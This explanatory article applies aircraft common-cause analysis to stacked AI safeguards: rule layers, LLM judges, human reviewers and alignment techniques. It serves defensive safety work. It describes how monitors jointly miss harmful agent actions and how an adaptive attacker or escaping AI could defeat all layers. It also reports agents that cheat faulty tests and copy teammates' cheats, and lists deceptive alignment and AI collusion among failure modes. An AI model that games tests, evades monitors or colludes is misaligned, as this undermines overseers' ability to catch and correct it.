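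These figures count an action as caught if a layer refers it to a human. If a referral counts as a miss, any two judges are equivalent to 1.22 to 1.44 independent layers, and the rule layer with any one judge is equivalent to 1.86 to 2.09. All four judges together are equivalent to 1.65.

How referrals are counted matters most for GPT-5.5, which referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions. Its miss rate is 1.4% if referrals count as catches and 9.8% if they do not. Five of Yang's conclusions changed depending on how referrals were counted. A referral prevents harm only if a person reviews the action before it takes effect, and Yang had no data on human reviewers.

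Using judges from different companies did not solve the problem. Yang added a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek and tested it on two of the three collections of actions. With referrals counted as misses, pairing the DeepSeek judge with each of the others was worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers, about the same as pairings within the Claude family. Pairings of GPT-5.5 with the Claude judges scored slightly higher, but Yang had no record of the exact GPT-5.5 version or settings used and draws no conclusion from the difference.

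A layer's own accuracy was also a poor guide to its value in a stack. Yang added rules for cloud services that cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% (counting referrals as misses), but the new rules caught nothing that any combination of three judges had missed. Similarly, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) found that estimates based on testing each safeguard separately understated how much got through the full stack in every comparison with enough resolution.

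### Limits of the evidence on AI layers

Yang's measurements don't cover adaptive attackers, who study the layers and change tactics to get past them. Such an attacker could write a harmful command that matches none of the 174 patterns and then work on deceiving the judge. A low joint miss rate on a fixed set of actions doesn't show that the layers would stop this.

The rule layer also did better on the collections of actions its developers had used to improve it. All three collections came from the project that built the layer. The developers had tuned the rules on one collection and added rules after seeing failures on another, and the layer missed about 6% of the harmful actions in each. In the third, which covered areas the rules did not target, such as cloud services and software supply chains, it missed 46 of 87 (53%). Even if its errors there were fully independent of a judge's, it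 would let through about half of the harmful actions the judge missed.

Yang found no detectable link between the rule layer's misses and those of any judge, but did not establish that they were independent. The odds ratio compares the odds of one layer missing an action when the other misses it with the odds when the other does not, so a ratio of 1 means no association. The standard for independence was a ratio between 0.5 and 2. The 90% interval was 0.37 to 1.79 for the rule layer and Opus, and 0.31 to 10.02 for the rule layer and GPT-5.5, which had only two joint misses. No pairing of the rule layer with a judge met the standard after correction for multiple tests.

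The main pattern held in a repeat with fixed model versions, even though some judges' individual miss rates changed considerably. It was weaker on a set of risky command-line programs from another research team, where every layer missed most cases. There, pairs of a rule layer and a judge fell only about halfway between complete overlap and independence, while pairs of judges remained much closer to complete overlap.

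It is also unclear why the judges fail together. They may find the same actions hard, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, or they may share a weakness from similar training or design. Yang scored each action's difficulty by how many of the other layers missed it, then estimated how much of the excess overlap between judges this difficulty explained. The estimates ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on which layers supplied the score and how referrals were counted. The score may be a poor measure of difficulty, so the unexplained overlap is not evidence of a shared weakness. Yang also tested whether disguised commands, such as encoded ones, were fooling pairs of judges, but the judges jointly missed them less often than other harmful actions.

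## How can the method be applied to layers of AI safeguards?

No aviation or AI standard calls for common cause analysis of AI safeguards, but several researchers have proposed borrowing its ideas. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), developers already combine several safeguards because each technique has limitations, a strategy known as defence-in-depth.

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, apply the aircraft terms to AI most directly. They suggest treating the theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, as a particular risk, because the effects could reach far beyond one application. They see shared training data as a common mode source, because two supposedly different models trained on it will probably have similar limitations. The same concern arises when developers adapt one base model both to do a task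 and to guard against mistakes in it.

They are especially doubtful about safety arguments in which an AI adviser vouches for another AI, which they consider prone to common mode failure unless the adviser is a different model with different training data. They also wrote a companion paper with Kester Clegg on layers of protection for general-purpose AI, which the University of York announced in *New white paper* (2024).

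Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, applies reasoning like the beta-factor calculation to layers of AI safeguards. Suppose that a shared cause, such as a flaw in a common base model, is present with a probability of at most γ. Without it, the layers miss harmful cases independently, with probabilities of at most ε₁, ε₂ and so on. Then

joint miss rate ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × ε₁ × ε₂ × …

If γ is 1% and each layer misses 10% of cases, this limit is 2.0% for two layers and 1.1% for three. As with redundant aircraft channels, more layers can't bring it below the 1% from the shared cause, so Eslamimehr recommends reducing γ by varying suppliers, training data and policies. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for keeping AI agents' actions lawful, similarly spreads safeguards across different mechanisms, models and organisations.

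### A worked example

The following system and its analysis are invented. A company uses an AI agent to maintain its customer database and wants to prevent any action that destroys or discloses customer records. It has four layers:

- safety training, which teaches the agent not to propose such actions
- fixed rules on tool calls, which block certain commands
- an LLM judge, which uses the same base model as the agent and reads every action that the rules let through
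- a human reviewer, who approves or rejects the actions that the judge flags.

An engineer might draw a fault tree with four misses under an AND gate. Four layers make six pairs, and the engineer would need an independence principle for each pair whose independence the argument relies on. Four of them are enough for this example:

1. No single cause may defeat both the safety training and the judge.
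2. No single cause may defeat both the safety training and the rules.
3. No single cause may defeat both the rules and the judge.
4. No single cause may defeat both the judge and the reviewer.

Zonal analysis identifies what the layers share because they run in the same place. Here the rules and the judge run on one server, so a crash stops both. If the system lets actions through when it gets no answer, the crash also disables the review layer, because the reviewer receives no flags. The agent's credentials allow it to edit the rules, so one mistaken command could delete the rule that would have stopped the next one. The judge and the reviewer also read the same log. If the log cuts off long commands, neither sees the end of those commands.

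The engineer then considers particular risks. If the base model's supplier has an outage, the agent and the judge both stop, which is harmless. An outage that stops only the judge is more dangerous. A surge in volume could overwhelm the reviewer, who can examine 60 actions an hour and normally receives 50. If the agent's workload triples, the judge flags 150 an hour, and 90 of them wait or get a hurried look. If someone steals the weights and runs the model elsewhere, the company's rules, judge and reviewer offer no protection. The thief could also study the model behind both the agent and the judge.

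The common mode question concerns how the company developed the layers. Suppose the agent and the judge share a base model that treats records as anonymous once the names are removed, even when other details identify the customers. The agent may then propose publishing such records, and the judge may approve for the same reason. Ghanem cites evidence that models acting as judges also favour models that resemble them.

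A shared definition of harm can defeat all four layers. The company may have used the same policy to train the agent, write the rules, and instruct the judge and the reviewer. If that policy covers customer records but omits the backup copies, all four layers may allow the agent to delete the backups, even though each is working as specified. If the same team also wrote the test set from this policy, the tests would not reveal the gap.

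### Why the reviewer is not a separate layer

The reviewer sees only what the judge flags. Suppose the judge fails to flag 10% of the harmful actions that reach it, and the reviewer wrongly approves 5% of those it does flag. Together they let through

10% + (90% × 5%) = 14.5%.

Multiplying the miss rates of the judge and the reviewer, as though they were independent layers, would give 0.5%. Even a perfect reviewer would not catch the 10% of harmful actions that the judge never flagged. Fewer harmful actions would get through if the system blocked everything the judge flagged. The reviewer's contribution is to release harmless actions that the judge flagged by mistake.

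To make the reviewer a separate layer, the company must use something other than the judge to choose what the reviewer sees. For example, a fixed rule could send every irreversible action for review. If the reviewer were as accurate on these actions as on flagged ones, 5% of the harmful ones would get through even if the judge missed them all. But the reviewer might be less attentive when most of the actions are harmless. The company could also send a random 2% of unflagged actions for review. This would prevent little harm, but it would help the company estimate how often the judge misses harmful actions.

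The engineer can record the main findings in the same way as for an aircraft:

| Principle | Shared cause | Effect | Protection | Residual exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and judge | Same base model | The agent proposes a harmful action and the judge allows it | Use a judge with a different base model and training data | Different models still miss some of the same cases |
| Training and rules | The agent's credentials can edit the rules | One bad action disables a rule | Give control of the rules to a separate account | Mistakes by the account's owner |
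| Rules and judge | Same server | A crash stops both checks | Block actions that have not passed both checks | Staff may bypass the block in a long outage |
| Judge and reviewer | The judge chooses what the reviewer sees | The reviewer never sees the judge's misses | Send all irreversible actions for review | Reversible actions that the judge misses |
| Judge and reviewer | Surge in volume | Flagged actions get little or no review | Hold actions until someone reviews them, and slow the agent | Hurried decisions |
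| All four | Same definition of harm | Every layer allows the same harmful action | Have a second team write its own list of harms | Harms that neither team thinks of |

The most serious finding combines the shared base model with the reviewer's dependence on the judge. If no rule covers an action, one mistaken assumption in the base model could lead the agent to propose it and the judge to pass it without a flag, so the reviewer would never see it. The fault tree shows four separate misses, but under the standard for aircraft they would count as a single failure.

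### Overlap among training techniques

The example treats safety training as one layer, but developers may combine several techniques to train a model. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined whether such techniques share failure modes, by which they mean conditions that give a technique a non-negligible chance of failing. Dung and Mai published the study in conference proceedings in July 2026. They chose seven techniques:

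- reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people prefer
- reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which another AI rates the answers using written principles
- weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model
- debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge
- representation engineering, which finds and alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty
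- Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals
- iterated amplification, in which a person divides hard tasks among weaker AIs and uses the results to train a stronger one.

They then judged whether each technique was vulnerable to each of seven failure modes:

| Failure mode | Vulnerable techniques |
|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to bear the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
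| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Models learn early in training to pretend to share human goals | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Training on a narrow task causes broad misbehaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
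| Lessons from safety training generalize dangerously | All except Scientist AI |

They left three cases undecided: the cost of debate, and the effects of capability growth and collusion on Scientist AI.

RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization have the same weaknesses, and RLHF differs from them only on collusion. Dung and Mai attribute most of this overlap to the standard training process that all three techniques use. A developer who combines them should therefore hesitate to count them as three separate layers. Debate and representation engineering make a better pair, because the only failure mode they clearly share is dangerous generalization. Researchers do not yet know whether developers can combine the two in practice.

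Dung and Mai reached these verdicts from published research, without running experiments. They call the analysis exploratory, and some verdicts are doubtful. For instance, they mark iterated amplification in their table as not prone to deception or collusion, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. The table also doesn't show how often two techniques would fail together, since a shared weakness may be severe in one and slight in the other. They left out monitoring and other controls on deployed systems, but consider these promising additions because they work so differently from the techniques in the table. The judge, rules and reviewer in the worked example are controls of this kind.

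### Failures that spread between agents

Cascading failures can also occur among AI agents that work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade code written just to satisfy the test and told agents to report any task they could not complete.

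In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of submitted code, which labelled each submission as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In one experiment, catching cheats did not fully stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them (34%) went on to cheat. The reviewer used the same model as the workers, so its high catch rate is evidence that a shared base model does not always make a judge miss an agent's misbehaviour. Sharing a model is still a reason to test the judge and agent together.

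If the company in the worked example ran many agents with a shared log, other agents might see a blocked action in the log and try it themselves. If misbehaviour rose from 7% to 34%, the agents would propose almost five times as many harmful actions. Even if the joint miss rate stayed the same, almost five times as many would get through, and the reviewer would have far more to check. The two percentages come from different experiments, so the comparison is only rough.

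The company could hide blocked actions from other agents, though Vaid has not tested whether this works. Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early enough. When the record did not label the cheat, a warning in the team chat reduced cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

The effect also depends on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming problems, so it is unclear how often such cascades would start in real deployments.

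### Intelligent adversaries

Some critics see little value in checking whether layers of AI safeguards tend to fail together, because an intelligent adversary could make even unrelated layers fail at the same time. A flock of birds that disables every engine on an aircraft does so by accident, but a human attacker, or an AI agent that wanted to escape control, might study the safeguards to find out how to disable them all.

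This is a good reason to distrust joint miss rates from ordinary cases. It is a weaker argument against searching for shared causes, because an adversary would look for them too. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, consider an attacker trying to break into a set of redundant servers. The attacker's work grows with the number of servers if each has its own well-chosen password, but an attacker who finds a defect shared by all of them can enter every server with little extra effort. Sometimes an attacker who enters one server can use it to corrupt the rest. Designers who remove such defects and connections force the attacker to defeat each server separately.

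Yang describes an earlier study in which one adaptive adversary attacked a seven-layer defence. In all 15 pairs of layers that the researchers could measure, the two layers tended to miss the same attacks, with correlation coefficients from 0.30 to 0.75. Every layer they measured depended on the same model, which could explain the result. But most of the correlation disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the difficulty of the attacks, and they could not establish the cause.

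Littlewood and Strigini also argue that probability applies to security even though attacks are deliberate, because the attacker is uncertain about the system and the owner is uncertain about the attacker. An adversary who doesn't know every layer can't be sure of getting past them all, and a failed attempt may alert the defenders. How much this helps depends on what the adversary can find out. In the worked example, the agent can edit the rules and so can presumably read them.

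Adversaries can also choose the type of attack most likely to succeed. Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring defences separately for each type of attack and making each layer strongest where the others are weakest. Suppose two checks each miss 5% of one type of attack and 40% of another, and that their misses are independent within each type. If both are weak against the same type, an adversary who chooses it will get past both 16% of the time. If they are weak against different types, either type will succeed only 2% of the time, although each check's average miss rate is the same in both cases.

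Some adversaries may be able to defeat every layer separately, even if the layers share no cause of failure. Common cause analysis can't protect against these adversaries, and stopping them would require stronger layers.

### Where the aircraft analogy breaks down

AI developers have no catalogue like aircraft engineers' lists of particular risks and shared sources. McDermid and colleagues found only early work on how general-purpose models fail. Researchers have identified broad problems, such as distributional shift, in which a model operates in conditions unlike those in its training data, but engineers must still work out how each would affect a particular application. If a self-driving car learned on French roads, for example, they would have to check whether German signs have the same meanings and sizes.

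AI models also change much faster than aircraft, because suppliers update them often and users can adapt them. If the company in the worked example chose a judge from another supplier, that supplier could later switch the judge to the agent's base model, and the two layers would lose their independence without the company doing anything. McDermid and colleagues consider traditional analysis by hand intractable at this pace and scale. They suggest building software tools for the analysis and perhaps using general-purpose AI to search for types of failure. But an AI that shares a base model with the layers it examines might overlook the same problems they do.

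The lack of an agreed specification may be the hardest difference to overcome. Engineers can say what a flap computer should do in each situation and recognise a departure from it. McDermid and colleagues point out that it is much harder to say what a general-purpose model should do. Developers can narrow the problem by analysing one application at a time. In the worked example, the company's policy on harm serves as the specification, but it is also a cause of failure that all four layers share.
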